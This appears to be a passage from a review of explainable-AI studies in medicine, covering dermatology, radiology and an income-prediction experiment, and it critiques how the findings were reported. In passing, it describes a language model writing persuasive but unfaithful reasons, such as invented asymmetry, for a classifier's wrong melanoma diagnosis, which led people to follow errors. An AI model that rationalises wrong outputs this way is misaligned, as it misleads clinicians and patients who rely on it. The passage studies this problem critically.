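Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation in two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the skin marks in 12 images were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. With its help, participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI's own 83.3%.

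Each participant saw one of four displays. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a GradCAM heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text from a language model | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text explanation had the largest average benefit but did the most damage when the AI was wrong. It mainly made people follow the AI more, like the imaginary persuasive explanation above. This helped on average because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, text would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

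The text could not have been a faithful account of the prediction, because one network classified the image and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for that answer. When the network mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the text described asymmetry that seemed to support that diagnosis. The similar images were also one-sided, because the software selected only images with the label the network had predicted.

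In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the language model's text, but the difference was not significant. Zewe therefore overstates the result in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* by reporting that clinicians performed best without an explanation.

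Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to medical expertise, and found that medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall much. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without changing the score.

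The physicians also left much of the AI's correct advice unused. With AI, their first choice was right in about 33% of cases and one of their three choices was right in about 60%, while the AI was right in about 79%. Their confidence did match their accuracy more closely when they had the text, though.

Participants who saw the AI's answer before making their own decision ended up about as accurate as those who decided first, but physicians who received text depended on the AI more. The share of these physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its answer first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion.

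The format of an explanation also matters. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how language models' explanations affect diagnosis in radiology. They found that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of alternative diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though they are used to that format.

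### Telling people how often the model is right

Developers can also tell clinicians how accurate a model is instead of explaining its outputs. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for medicine, based on an experiment with 272 participants. It reports that stating the model's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did.

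The experiment, originally reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), used a non-medical task. US adults recruited through the website Prolific saw details such as a person's age, education and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more and received a bonus for correct answers. The AI was correct on 32 of the 40.

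| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with advance notice that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the original model would be wrong. The tree grouped people by their characteristics. For each new person, the display showed the percentage of people in their group whom the original model had classified correctly, such as 82.5%.

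This information lies between the patient and dataset levels, because the software selects the group to suit one patient but the figure is based on many other people. Unlike a disease-level explanation, it shows how often the model is right rather than what the model relies on.

Showing doctors how often a model is right on similar cases could help them decide when to check its predictions. For example, the pneumothorax model was correct for 90% of the patients it flagged who had a chest drain, but only 60% of those without one. A doctor who saw "60% correct on similar X-rays" would know to check the image carefully, without having to interpret a heat map.

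The evidence for showing people a model's accuracy on similar cases is weaker than the 2026 paper suggests. Only the groups that saw the model's confidence or its accuracy on similar people did significantly better than the group without AI, and Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Judging by the published standard errors, the 2.5-point advantage of similar-case accuracy over the prediction alone could easily be due to chance. An ordinary confidence score helped at least as much as similar-case accuracy.

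Behzad and colleagues' original results point against another claim by Gurney and colleagues, that similar-case accuracy was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues chose the eight errors so that the extra information was a proper warning for half of them and falsely reassuring for the rest. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw similar-case accuracy were less likely to follow the errors that came with a warning, but more likely to follow the falsely reassuring ones. They followed the falsely reassuring errors slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but this difference was not significant.

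A hospital would have to choose the groups carefully. If the software grouped pneumothorax patients by age and sex alone, the figure would average over patients with and without drains and hide the failure again. Narrower groups contain fewer patients, which makes the figure less precise. If the model were correct for 33 of 40 similar patients, its accuracy would be 82.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 91%.

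The finding on overall accuracy has some support from medicine. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of prostate MRI, radiologists saw their own accuracy from an earlier session, the AI's accuracy, and the accuracy of the two together. This did not significantly improve their decisions with AI. Radiologists cannot tell from overall accuracy which predictions to doubt, though it can help a hospital choose a model.

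A system can also show clinicians the similar cases themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes a system that retrieves chest X-rays with a similar label and leaves the clinician to judge whether they match the patient's. Accuracy improved, particularly for radiologists who had been unsure of their diagnosis. But a few matching images, unlike a success rate, do not show how often the model is wrong about such patients.

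### What clinicians and patients want

Clinicians may like and trust an explanation that is not faithful. In a survey described in the imaging review, 97 clinicians rated GradCAM maps highly for understandability and trust. Yet GradCAM did worst of the methods that Arends and colleagues tested by damaging the highlighted parts of ECGs. The survey concerned other models, for which the maps may have been more faithful, but clinicians' ratings cannot establish that. A developer could therefore win trust by adding a convincing display to a model without improving the model.

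Interviews suggest that many clinicians want more practical information than an account of how a model works. Mingels and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, whereas the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their normal work. The clinicians' needs depended on their role. They left much of the responsibility for trust to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

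Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, and clinicians may not make better decisions with the explanations they prefer. Still, the clinicians' request is reasonable, because a nurse who receives a sepsis alert may need to know whether to repeat a blood test or call a doctor, and a chart of SHAP values doesn't include that information.

Patients and doctors prefer somewhat different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that gave clinical scenarios to doctors and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the doctors with counterfactual explanations. The imaging review describes a consistent finding that 118 people without medical expertise understood, trusted and liked counterfactuals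 more than two kinds of attribution.

Counterfactual explanations probably appeal to patients because they sound like advice, so a hospital that uses them should say whether the change they describe would improve the patient's health or only the model's prediction.

### Has anyone compared the three levels?

None of these trials directly compared patient-level, disease-level and dataset-level explanations. Most compared a prediction accompanied by a patient-level explanation, usually a heat map or a list of contributions, with a prediction alone. So the trials cannot show whether a doctor who had studied a disease-level explanation would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

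*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) describes the closest study, a small qualitative one by Naiseh and colleagues. Sixteen physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs discussed five kinds of explanation: local, global, counterfactual, example-based and confidence-based. They generally welcomed explanations but remained sceptical of them. The study covered the patient and dataset levels but not the disease level, and interviews could not establish which kind of explanation led to better prescriptions.

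A proper comparison would randomly assign clinicians to see the model's prediction alone or with one of the three levels of explanation. It would measure how often they decide correctly, separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. It should also include a subgroup on which the model fails, such as pneumothorax patients without chest drains. The design would need to account for timing, because clinicians can read a patient-level explanation during a case but would probably study disease-level and dataset-level explanations beforehand and have to remember them.
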